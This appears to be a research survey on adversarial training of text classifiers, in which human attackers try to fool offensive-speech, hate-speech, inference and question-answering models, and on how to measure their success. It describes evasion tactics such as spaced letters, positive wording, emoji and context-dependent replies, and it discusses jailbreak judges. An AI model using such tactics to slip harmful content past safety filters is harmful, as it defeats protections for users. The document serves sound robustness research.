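# Why hardened classifiers are harder for human attackers to break, and how to keep people finding failures

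## How people are used to find a classifier's failures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam or not spam, hateful or harmless, or conclusions that follow from a passage and those that don't. One way to make a classifier more reliable is to pay people to find inputs it sorts wrongly, then train it on those inputs. Researchers call this adversarial training. The people are called attackers, although in most published studies they were crowdworkers or contractors with no hostile purpose.

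Each time attackers find a failure and trainers repair it, the next attacker has one fewer to find, so an hour of work yields fewer failures against a hardened classifier (one already trained on earlier failures) than against the original. In *Dynabench*, a paper that introduced a web platform for collecting such failures, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) expected costs to rise over successive rounds for this reason. The failures are both training examples and the main evidence of what the classifier still gets wrong, so trainers have less of both as failures become harder to find.

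Even when people find fewer failures per hour, the remaining failures may be harmful. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is about systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. If a classifier fails on one input in a million, a random test of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a system that handles 100 million inputs will fail about a hundred times. A person searching for failures may find one sooner than random testing would.

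The experiments from 2019 to 2022 used models far weaker than today's. For example, the classifier that Ziegler and colleagues trained had 304 million parameters. The figures from these experiments apply only to the models tested.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the input is more likely to be harmful. Whoever runs the classifier chooses a threshold, the score above which it rejects an input.

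A hypothetical filter reads 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, it rejects 180 of the harmful messages and lets 20 through. Those 20 are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. It also rejects 98 of the 9,800 harmless messages. These are false positives, at a rate of 1%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 and the classifier itself stays the same, the filter lets only 4 harmful messages through (2%) but rejects 980 harmless ones (10%).

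How far developers can lower the threshold depends on how much harm a false positive does. A forum that deletes one harmless post in ten will soon lose its users, but a program that writes text can discard a sentence and write another. Ziegler and colleagues built a filter for injuries in generated stories and could reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences with almost no loss of quality.

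A stricter threshold also lengthens the attacker's search, even without retraining the classifier, because it is harder to write a harmful message that scores below 0.1 than one that scores below 0.5. Any comparison of two classifiers by the effort needed to attack them has to account for their thresholds.

### One round of attack and retraining

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on existing data to detect offensive messages. They asked crowdworkers to break it by submitting messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They then trained a new version on those messages along with the older data, and repeated the process with the new version.

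*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly how labels are checked. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. An attacker receives a passage and a target label and tries to write a sentence that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. The interface immediately shows the probability the model assigns to each label, so the attacker can see whether a change of wording helped. The attacker continues until the model errs or the tries run out.

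One passage in their collection explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The attacker, who had to write a sentence that contradicted the passage, wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model classed the sentence as following from the passage. This was only a claimed failure, since the mistake might have been the attacker's. Other people then read the pair. One agreed with the attacker, another chose "neither", and a third agreed with the attacker, which made it a verified failure. If the disagreement had persisted, the researchers would have thrown the example out.

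At the end of the round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the collected sentences and earlier data, set some verified failures aside for testing, and had the attackers try to fool the new model. From the second round on, they trained several versions and picked one at random for each turn, so that attackers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. In later rounds, Dinan and colleagues counted a message only if it got past both the original classifier and the newest one. Such measures guard against a danger that Kiela and colleagues describe, which is that attackers may concentrate so heavily on one weakness that the retrained model loses what it learned in earlier rounds. They therefore recommend testing each new model on the data from all rounds.

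### Why the attackers are people

For images, a computer can do much of the attacking. It is allowed to change a photograph's pixels only slightly, so a picture of a cat is certainly still a picture of a cat. If the classifier's answer changes, that is a failure, and nobody has to check the label.

Automatic attacks are harder to use on text. Dinan and colleagues point out that a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning in a way that a person notices and a weaker model does not. Removing "never" from "I would never hurt you" turns a reassurance into a threat, so someone has to read the edited sentence and decide its correct label. Restricting the program to edits that are nearly sure to preserve meaning, such as swapping synonyms, avoids this problem but leaves most of the language unexplored. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues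 (2021) mainly criticize the limited diversity of automatic attacks, which tend to stick to one kind of change, such as paraphrase or syntax. Real abusers aren't limited in this way, and can write a threat entirely in polite words.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to have a language model write the attacks, without much success. They also argue that, in principle, if a program could label inputs more accurately than the current classifier, one could extract that ability, and the result would be the new best classifier. This is a good argument when the two programs need about the same computing power. It is weaker when the better judge is too slow or expensive to check every input in daily use but affordable during training, which is how Ziegler and colleagues describe the role of human labellers. A large language model could in principle fill that role for a small classifier.

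Studies from 2026 found that automated judges were often unreliable at deciding whether an attack had worked. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers that language models gave to harmful requests. Three general chat models, instructed to grade the answers, caught between 6% and 65% of those that people had judged harmful. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that for some attacks, especially those that generate many answers and keep the best, one positive verdict from an automated judge gives little confidence that the attack worked. People are therefore still needed to check the results, even when a machine runs the attack.

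### Fooling rate, tries per failure and time per failure

The fooling rate is the share of attackers' submissions that the classifier gets wrong. The rate means little without knowing whether anyone verified the failures. In Nie and colleagues' first round, the model disagreed with the attacker on 29.7% of submissions, but verified failures made up 18.3%.

Tries per failure is the average number of attempts an attacker makes for each success. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), where attackers wrote questions about pictures, it was about five. If attackers never give up, the number is one divided by the fooling rate, so a rate of 10% means ten tries. This formula no longer holds when tries are capped. Nie and colleagues raised their cap from five to ten after the first round, and a higher cap can raise the average even if the model is no better.

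Time per failure is total attacker time divided by the number of verified failures. It depends on the fooling rate as follows:

time per failure = average time per attempt ÷ verified fooling rate

Because the speed of work enters one measure and not the other, they can disagree. The numbers in this table are invented.

| One hour of work | Attempts | Verified failures | Fooling rate | Tries per failure | Time per failure |
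|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 30 | 3 | 10% | 10 | 20 min |
| Same classifier, attacker works twice as fast and less carefully | 60 | 3 | 5% | 20 | 20 min |
| Hardened classifier, attacker plans each attempt | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 60 min |

The top two rows use the same classifier, but the fooling rate makes it look as if the classifier improved between them, and as if hardening had no effect. Time per failure correctly shows that the classifier did not change in the first case and that hardening helped in the second. It is also closer to what a developer pays for.

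Real data show a milder version of the disagreement. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia passages and counted how often a question-answering model got them wrong. Workers who wrote from scratch produced verified failures at a rate of 0.63%, and workers who received machine-written drafts did so at 0.62%. The drafts made the writing quicker but did not make the questions harder, so each failure took about 145 minutes with drafts and 192 without.

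Sometimes the fooling rate is not available. Ziegler and colleagues' interface let contractors submit a text only once its score was below the threshold, so the classifier had already accepted every submission, and time was the natural thing to measure instead.

Success rates for attacks on language models can also mislead because many researchers count success per goal, not per attempt. If each attempt at a forbidden question succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts at each question and the other had one. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. The paper concludes that comparing the two resulting percentages cannot show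 which method is better.

### What else moves the numbers

Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as the sign of a better model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". The inference depends heavily on that assumption. Wallace and colleagues could check part of it by running 20 rounds against a model updated after each round and another 20 against a model left unchanged. The fooling rate fell for the updated model and stayed roughly level for the fixed one, which is good evidence that retraining caused the fall. But the fixed model's rate still varied from round to round, and Wallace and colleagues attribute this to which workers took part.

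Motivation can matter as much as skill. In the experiment of Bartolo and colleagues, workers who saw the model's answers and earned a bonus for each verified failure reached a fooling rate of 1.86%, about three times that of workers who were simply writing questions. The time per failure dropped from 192 minutes to 81. The model was the same for both groups. (The bonus and the sight of the model's answers came together, so their separate effects are unknown.)

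The time needed to find a failure also depends on whether attackers work alone or in groups. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports person-time, which is the length of each session multiplied by the number of people in it. A lone attacker needed about 26 minutes of person-time per failure, a pair 46 and a group of three 73. In clock time, pairs took about 23 minutes and groups of three about 24, so the extra people added very little. Pairs were therefore slightly faster than lone attackers by clock time but much slower by person-time, though the counts are small, with only five failures for the groups of three.

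Then there is the strictness of the checking. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an imperfect judge, and it applies equally to human verifiers. Let g be the share of claimed failures that are genuine, s the share of genuine ones that the verifiers confirm, and e the share of false claims that they confirm by mistake. They will then confirm this share of all claims:

s·g + e·(1 − g)

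Suppose verifiers confirm 90% of genuine claims (s = 0.9) and 20% of false ones (e = 0.2). Against a weak classifier, where 80% of claims are genuine, they confirm 76% of all claims, and about one in twenty of the confirmed failures is false. Against a hardened classifier, where perhaps only 20% of claims are genuine, they confirm 34%, and nearly half of those are false. The verifiers' error rates haven't changed, but their errors now make the classifier look weaker than it is and put wrong labels into its next training set.

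The drop in g is invented, but a real drop is plausible. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors tended to write borderline examples, whose correct label careful people dispute, particularly against the more robust classifiers. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attackers' texts and 0.4% of ordinary ones. Stricter rules reduce the errors but make studies hard to compare. Bartolo and colleagues found a far lower fooling rate than the 8.8% in an earlier experiment. They thought a stronger model and tighter checking were both responsible, but could not say how much each contributed.

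Researchers can hold most of these things steady within a single study. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without saying which one. Contractors clocked in, and the system clocked them out after five idle minutes. Two other people labelled every text, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers aimed for equal hours on each classifier, not equal numbers of texts, because some contractors might be better at attacking one classifier than another, and fixed quotas could have biased the comparison.

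## Offensive and hateful messages: two classifiers attacked over several rounds

In 2019, and again between September 2020 and January 2021, researchers had people attack a classifier for abusive messages over several rounds. Both times more than half of the attackers' messages got past the original classifier and fewer than a third got past the last one. But other things besides retraining also changed between rounds, and neither project had the controls that Ziegler and colleagues used, so retraining may not explain the whole drop.

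### Five points, two tries for each

Dinan and colleagues first trained BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, on about 115,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. They counted a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly online chat with a stranger.

Crowdworkers played for five points at a time, with two tries per point to get a message past the classifier. They saw the classifier's verdict after each try. The points earned them no money. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

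These scores overstate how often a single message succeeded, because attackers had two tries at each point. In the third round 18.3% of messages got through, down from 74.3% in the first. At 18.3% per message, an attacker with two tries has about a 33% chance of winning a point (1 − 0.817²), which comes to 1.7 points out of five, close to the reported score. These rates depend on each attacker's own judgment that a message was offensive. Dinan and colleagues report that the messages were clearly offensive, but they did not have other people confirm every one.

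From the second round on, attackers had to beat the original classifier as well as the newest one, but this requirement barely lowered the scores. The original classifier was the only one to stop 0.6% of messages in the second round and 0.8% in the third, while the newest was the only one to stop 44.7% and 64.9%. Against the newest classifier alone, 19.1% of the same third-round messages would have got through instead of 18.3%.

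Greater strictness may have contributed more, but it can't be the main explanation. When the original classifier flagged a Wikipedia comment, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the version that people attacked in the second round and 73% for the third-round version. The later versions raised more false alarms, as any classifier does when its threshold is lowered. But on 900 harmless chat messages, the first retraining increased false alarms only from 16 to 25, while the retrained version caught 70 of 100 attack messages that the original had accepted and that it hadn't been trained on.

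Unlike Wallace and colleagues in their later study, Dinan and colleagues had no group that kept attacking an unchanged classifier. Differences in who took part or how hard they tried could therefore also have affected the scores, although such a steep fall would be hard to explain that way.

### What attackers wrote once swearing stopped working

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues asked other crowdworkers to write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained a word from a list of profanities, compared with 2.6% of the attackers' messages in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the comparison messages, 5.8% of the first-round attacks and 9.8% of the third-round attacks.

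People also read 100 ordinary messages and 100 first-round attacks without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 19% of the attacks and 11% of the ordinary messages, and 14% of the attacks required some knowledge of the world, compared with 8% of the ordinary messages. One attacker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Another message was offensive only to a reader who knows that many cultures object to eating cats. These samples are small and come from the first round only, so they show that attackers used figurative language from the start, but not that they used more of it as the classifier improved.

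Dinan and colleagues had set aside 100 attack messages from each round for testing. The version trained on all three rounds caught 86 of those from the first round, 59 from the second and 50 from the third. A version trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages caught 58, 20 and 8. Nobody had attacked this second version, yet it also did worse on later rounds, so the later messages must have been harder for classifiers of this kind in general, not only for the one people were attacking. Training on attack messages clearly helped more than training on ordinary offensive ones, but the classifier still missed half of the third-round test messages after training on others from that round.

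### Letting attackers use the conversation

After the third round, Dinan and colleagues changed the task by showing crowdworkers the beginning of a friendly chat and asking for an offensive reply. The classifier was the most hardened one so far, but it had learned from single messages. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless as an answer to most questions but not to "Should I hurt myself?" When one person mentioned working at a gas station, the attacker replied, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station".

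The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. The replies were also shorter, at about 37 characters compared with 46 in the third round, because the conversation supplied part of their meaning.

The size of the effect is uncertain because two of the reported figures appear to conflict. According to the breakdown of verdicts, 76.8% of the replies got past both classifiers. But people had two tries per point, so an average score of 2.89 out of five means that at most about 41% did, unless many people gave up after one try. The two figures must count different things, or one of them is wrong. Both are well above the third round's 18.3%, so the attack did become easier.

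The classifier could hardly have learned to stop these replies from more single messages, since what made them offensive often lay outside the message. Dinan and colleagues therefore collected 3,000 offensive replies and trained new versions of the classifier on 2,400 of them. They measured these versions with F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. The best version scored 66.4 out of 100 with the conversation as part of its input and 59.0 without it. The gap is smaller than one might expect, probably because many of the replies could be recognized from their own wording, whether by a hint of rudeness or a style unlike that of the harmless chats.

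There was no second round with conversations, so it is unknown how soon retraining would have made this attack difficult again.

### Four rounds of hateful messages

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) worked with fewer attackers and trained them much more thoroughly. They hired 20 people at £16 an hour, gave them half a day of training and met with them daily. Their classifier was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which they first trained on nearly 469,000 messages from 11 existing collections.

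They defined hate as abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Insulting a person for other reasons did not count. Unlike the crowdworkers of 2019, their attackers could make the classifier fail in either direction, by writing a hateful message that it labeled harmless or a harmless one that it labeled hateful.

| Round | Entries | New guidance for attackers | Total fooling rate | Agreement between validators (alpha) |
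|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | None: attackers used their own ideas | 54.7% | Not reported |
| 2 | 9,996 | A list of known weaknesses | 34.3% | 0.815 |
| 3 | 9,950 | Real hateful content as inspiration; no templates | 27.8% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10,152 | As in round 3, with an assigned target group | 27.7% | 0.52 |

Other annotators checked the label of every entry that fooled the classifier, and experts settled disputes, but the paper does not state whether the fooling rates were calculated before or after these checks. The paper's text and table also give conflicting rates for hateful and harmless entries, so only the totals are usable. Those are also in some doubt, because for the same four rounds Kiela and colleagues report an overall rate of 43.9%, while Vidgen and colleagues report 36.6%.

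The largest drop, from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second, coincided with a change in the task. From the second round on, half of all entries were made by minimally editing other entries to reverse the correct label, for example by replacing a minority group with "the local council". Attackers made these edits without seeing the classifier's verdict, and the published rates seem to include them. Seeing the verdict helps an attacker. *Learning from the Worst* reports that attackers adjusted their messages in response to it, and in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people who misled a lie-detection classifier lowered its confidence gradually over successive attempts. Some of the drop may therefore have come from attackers editing without the verdict and not from a better classifier.

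### Lists of weaknesses, real examples and a ban on templates

For the second round, Vidgen and colleagues drew up 22 suggestions for attackers, based on earlier research on how such classifiers fail. To get hate past the classifier, an attacker could hide it in a long sentence, phrase it as a rhetorical question, put spaces between the letters of a word, or use positive words such as "love". To make the classifier reject something harmless, an attacker could swear about a bad day, quote hateful words to condemn them, or complain about a black cat.

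A list like this saves attackers from rediscovering known weaknesses, but it also steers them towards those weaknesses. The effect may be visible in the results on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test messages. The original classifier got 60% right and the fourth-round version 95%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that their list covers much the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so the two are not fully independent. The higher score is good evidence that the classifier no longer had the weaknesses HateCheck tests for, but only weak evidence about any others.

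In the second round, attackers would also find a sentence that fooled the classifier, such as "[group] are [negative attribute]", and enter it repeatedly with different groups filled in. They did this to make the collection cover many groups and to raise their fooling rate.

Templates can raise an attacker's score but soon stop being useful for training. If one sentence fools the classifier, 20 versions of it may count as 20 failures, even though they all exploit the same weakness. Once the training data contain many copies, the classifier can learn a simple rule that handles the whole pattern, and further copies then neither fool it nor improve it. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after this round. The ban probably made the collection more varied, but it also removed an easy way to score, so it may account for part of the drop from 34.3% to 27.8%.

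Some second-round attackers had also written messages that nobody would post while trying to follow their assigned suggestions. In the third round, attackers therefore looked for real hateful content online and used it as inspiration, but they had to change it substantially before submitting it. *Hatevolution* (2025), which re-tested classifiers from this project, also raises the concern that repeated adversarial training can fill the training data with unrealistic messages.

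An independent experiment on classifying the sentiment of reviews gives some support for starting from real text. Kiela and colleagues asked some workers to edit a sentence from a real review and others to invent one. The edited sentences used more varied language.

In the fourth round, each attacker also received a target group, such as Muslims or women, and searched forums hostile to that group for the most subtle material. They looked for difficult harmless examples too, including neutral discussions of the group.

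### The price in agreement

As the search moved towards subtler content, the people who checked the labels agreed less often. Vidgen and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half of all messages are hateful, two people labelling at random in that proportion would disagree half the time, so an alpha of 0.8 corresponds to disagreement on about 10% of messages, and 0.5 to about 25%. The reported values for newly written entries were 0.815 in the second round, 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth.

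The drop in agreement is unsurprising because the content had changed. The share of hateful entries that attacked a group only implicitly rose from 15% in the second round to 24% in the third and 29% in the fourth. Annotators tend to disagree more about such entries, which also fooled the classifier more often than most other types, 46.4% of the time overall compared with 18.2% for threats. The later alpha values are not unusually low for the field. Vidgen and colleagues mention an earlier collection of abusive comments with an alpha of 0.45.

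Alpha in this project can be low even when validators agreed on whether a message was hateful. They could also flag an entry because it seemed unrealistic or because they disagreed about the type of hate or the group it targeted, and the calculation counts a flag as a rejection of the label. The share of entries that went to an expert was 7.6% in the second round, 9.9% in the third and 9.5% in the fourth, a much smaller rise than the fall in alpha. More of the later failures were probably disputable, like the borderline injuries that contractors wrote for Ziegler and colleagues, but alpha may exaggerate the change.

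### Why the fooling rate stopped falling

Between the third and fourth rounds the total fooling rate barely changed, from 27.8% to 27.7%. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the classifier was still improving, but that their attackers were improving too. By then some of the attackers had spent weeks studying the classifier's mistakes.

Their test results make a simpler explanation at least as likely: the classifier had nearly stopped improving. On test messages from the fourth round, the version attacked in round 3 had an average F1 of 74.8 and the version attacked in round 4 had 76.0. On test messages from the third round, the newer version scored slightly lower than the older one (75.9 against 77.0), even though its training data included other messages from that round. By contrast, the previous retraining had raised the score on those third-round messages from 62.9 to 77.0.

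The mix of training data may be one reason. Vidgen and colleagues tried including one or more copies of each new round's messages, and kept whichever version did best on the latest data. This led them to use a hundred copies of each second-round message but only one of each third-round message, so third-round messages made up less than 1% of the fourth-round classifier's training data. Such a small share makes a large change in the classifier less likely, though the messages may still have been useful.

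Changes in the group of attackers could also have raised or lowered the fooling rate. Ten of the 20 joined only for the last four weeks. They had less practice, which should have lowered the rate, but the classifier had not been trained on their style, which could have raised it. When Vidgen and colleagues tested a classifier on messages by people whose writing was absent from its training data, its performance dropped substantially.

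The guidance also changed. Disputable entries may have become more common, which could have kept the fooling rate up even as clear failures became rarer.

The design can't separate these explanations, because the classifier, the guidance and the content all changed together each round. Isolating the classifier's effect would have required some attackers in round 4 to work against the round 3 version without knowing it, and isolating the effect of the guidance would have required some to continue without an assigned group. A fooling rate based only on entries that every validator accepted would have shown how much disputable content contributed. This would have required no new experiment, at least for newly written entries, because three to five people had checked each one that fooled the classifier.

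### Clear cases in German

Later work suggests that agreement does not have to fall when people attack a classifier repeatedly. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, ran four rounds against a German hate speech classifier with about 335 million parameters. From the start, they told their attackers to write only messages that were clearly hateful or clearly not hateful.

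Each round used a different method. In the first, attackers worked from their own ideas. In the second, they checked machine translations that the German classifier had got wrong, made from English messages collected by Vidgen and colleagues. They could also write new messages inspired by these translations. In the third, the researchers ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, which were unlikely to contain hate. It labelled 8,056 of them hateful. Annotators read 3,227 of these and marked only 87 as hateful. Nearly all the rest were false alarms, found without anyone having to write new messages. In the fourth, attackers edited difficult messages from earlier rounds to reverse the correct label.

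The fooling rate was 41.3% in the first round and 34.5% for new messages in the second. In the fourth round, it was 37.8% for edited messages and 31.3% for new ones. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (another statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.83 in the first round, 0.99 for new messages in the second, and 0.89 in the fourth.

So attackers kept finding failures without moving toward messages whose labels people disputed. But the comparison with English is loose. There were only 138 new messages in the second round and 160 in the fourth. After the first round, Goldzycher and colleagues also clarified which groups of migrants the definition covered and how to treat quotations of hate, which would have raised agreement whatever the attackers did.

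They then checked which method gave the most useful training data, using 800 examples from each round. Messages that people had written or edited helped the classifier more than translations or newspaper sentences. A mixture of 800 examples from all four rounds helped most.

### Adding emoji

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the attack on the English classifier using emoji. They took a newer language model that other researchers had already trained on the data from all four earlier rounds, and had ten trained attackers write messages that each contained at least one emoji. The classifier had seen few emoji in training, and more than 60% of the newly written messages fooled it. That rate was about 35 percentage points higher than in the fourth round, and also higher than in the first.

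As with the conversations of 2019, a new kind of input gave attackers easy failures against a classifier that had become hard to fool with the old kind. For emoji at least, one retraining removed most of those easy failures. The rate fell by 24 points after the first retraining on about 2,000 emoji messages, half of them edits, and by only one point after the next.

Kirk and colleagues asked for messages that were clearly hateful or clearly harmless, and three annotators labelled each one. Agreement on newly written messages, again corrected for chance, stayed high this time, between 0.90 and 0.91 in all three rounds. Annotators therefore did not disagree more when the fooling rate flattened in the last round, although three weekly rounds are a short trial. In the first round, attackers often replaced the name of a group with an emoji. By the last, the classifier recognized that trick, and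 attackers had turned to irony and mockery.

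## Sentence inference and questions about images: tasks where unaided people kept succeeding

A hate speech classifier decides the same thing about every message, but a natural language inference model has to compare each sentence with its own passage, so an attacker can draw on anything the passage mentions. Nie and colleagues gave one attacker a news report about a motorcyclist who had left the road and hit a lamppost. The attacker wrote that the lamppost was stationary. This follows from the report, since lampposts don't move, but the model classified the sentence as neither following from the report nor contradicting it.

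Other attackers used idioms, arithmetic or presuppositions (things a sentence takes for granted without stating them). After reading about a journalist's assassination, one wrote that somebody had "laid waste to" him, and the model failed to label this as following from the passage. Another read about a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film and wrote, in 2019, that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. The model labeled this a contradiction. A third passage stated that a hospital and a medical faculty "will integrate" care, teaching and research, which presupposes that they hadn't yet done so. The model labeled that presupposition a contradiction too.

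Crowdworkers can write such sentences without special training, and developers can't easily anticipate them. Training on the lamppost sentence may teach a model about lampposts, but it will hardly help with the ages of horror films. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 verified failures from each round by the kind of reasoning they required. Between 53% and 63% depended on outside knowledge or additional facts, and many required several kinds of reasoning at once.

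Reasoning about numbers played a part in 38% of failures in the first round, 32% in the second and 10% in the third. (The paper's text gives 17% for the third round, but its reported average fits the lower figure.) The model may have become better with numbers, but the share of passages containing a number also fell, from 73% in the second round to 42% in the third.

### Three rounds with crowdworkers

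Nie and colleagues collected about 19,000 sentences in the first round, 47,000 in the second and 103,000 in the third. The error rates below are shares of the sentences that attackers submitted.

| Round | Model attacked | Passages | Claimed error rate | Verified error rate | Mean tries | Mean time per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 s |
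| 2 | RoBERTa, several versions | Wikipedia | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several versions | Mixed | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa, several versions | Wikipedia | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 s |

On Wikipedia passages, which appeared in all three rounds, the verified error rate fell each time, from 18.33% to 8.07% and then to 6.92%. Across all passages, the third round looks slightly easier for attackers than the second, but the overall rates aren't directly comparable because the third round added new kinds of text, including news, fiction, practical instructions and transcripts of trials and debates.

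Most of the drop came between the first two rounds, when the attackers also began to face a stronger type of model. The change of model may have contributed at least as much to the drop as the training on attackers' sentences. BERT got every first-round test sentence wrong because Nie and colleagues had selected only sentences that fooled it. After training on other first-round sentences, it got 44.2% right, where guessing would score about 33%. RoBERTa got 54.0% right before training on any of the attackers' sentences, and 68.7% afterward.

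The higher limit on tries from the second round on would also have lowered the error rate by itself. Attackers could make five more attempts on a passage after failing five times, so the extra attempts were on the hardest passages.

The second and third rounds are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa and the same limit on tries. Between the two rounds, Nie and colleagues added about 45,000 second-round sentences to the training data. The verified error rate on Wikipedia passages fell by only about a seventh, and the mean time per verified example dropped slightly. However, pay rose with each round, and attackers earned a bonus for verified failures. Better pay may have led them to work harder or faster, which would hide some of the model's improvement.

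Checking also removed a larger share of the claimed failures as the models improved. Other people confirmed about 62% in the first round, 49% in the second and 47% on the third round's Wikipedia passages. This would happen if genuine failures became rarer while attackers made as many mistakes as before. In the test sets, agreement between the attackers and the people who checked their sentences fell only slightly (0.74, 0.67 and 0.68, corrected for chance). But the test sets contained only sentences that had passed the check, so these figures are little evidence of how disputable the rejected ones were.

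The reported times probably understate the work. In the second round, the verified error rate was 8.07%, so attackers made about 12 attempts for every verified failure, but the reported mean is 6.4 tries. The average seems to leave out attempts that produced no failure or one that the checkers rejected. A rough correction is to divide the time per try by the verified error rate. A second-round try took about 56 seconds (355 ÷ 6.4), which gives between 11 and 12 minutes per verified failure. The same calculation gives about 5 minutes for the first round and 11 for the third round's Wikipedia passages. Even the corrected times are shorter than those Ziegler and colleagues measured for their injury filter.

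In the later rounds, sentences that fooled one version of RoBERTa usually fooled the others. Together, the versions got only about 20% of the resulting test sentences right, well below chance, so the attackers were not just exploiting quirks of one model's training. Training on the attackers' sentences fixed only part of the problem. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds got 73.8% of the first-round test sentences right, 48.9% of the second-round ones and 44.4% of the third-round ones.

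### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues designed their experiment so that fewer things changed at once. Throughout, they used the same ten passages from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of the physicist Michael Faraday. They also simplified the task to two labels, for whether or not a sentence followed from the passage.

Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. The first wrote without a model, the second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers wrote ten sentences about a passage at a time. Those with a model saw its answer after each sentence and earned a bonus for every verified failure. Nobody could join more than one group, and the groups worked in parallel at the same time of day.

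The fixed model serves as the control. Over 20 rounds on the same ten passages, attackers might run out of ideas or lose interest, or less able people might replace them. Any of these would lower the fooling rate against both models, but it fell only against the updated one. The control isn't perfect, since the two groups consisted of different people. But differences in ability would more likely make the rate fluctuate than fall steadily.

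People could still fool the updated model in the last round. One person wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which followed from the passage, and the model got it wrong. Such sentences took more effort to write. Sentences written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.9 against the fixed model and 10.1 with no model. Their grammar also became more complex from round to round, while the grammar of sentences from the other two groups stayed about the same.

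This experiment probably makes hardening look faster than it would be on open-ended text. Wallace and colleagues used few passages so that the model could improve quickly, and by the end it had trained on about 700 sentences per passage. Nie and colleagues collected about 16 per passage across more than 10,000 passages. A new passage gives an attacker new facts to use, and the model may have seen nothing like them.

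### Whether the failures made better training data

To compare the three groups' sentences as training data, Wallace and colleagues had researchers write about 1,000 test sentences on the same ten passages, with no model to beat. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences did best. Its accuracy then levelled off, while training on sentences written against the updated model continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on those sentences got 84.4% of the test right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter got about 79% right. The model trained on sentences written against the fixed model scored in between, and people scored 93.2%.

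Wallace and colleagues attribute the reversal to the variety of the adversarial sentences. A model can't generalize much from a small set of difficult, dissimilar sentences, but a large set covers more of the language than ordinary sentences do. Sentences written against the updated model cost about twice as much each because they took longer to write and check. They could still be better value, since adding more ordinary sentences had almost stopped helping.

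An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages, randomly assigning them to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a different language model, ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. All received the same base pay, and workers with a model could double theirs by fooling it with every question. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from an adversarial group and the group with no model.

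Training on adversarial questions usually helped on tests that other people had written to fool models. On one of them, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On tests from other sources, training on adversarial questions usually led to worse results than training on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT did significantly worse on 9 of 12 outside collections after training on questions written to fool it than after training on ordinary questions. On six of them the gap was more than ten percentage points.

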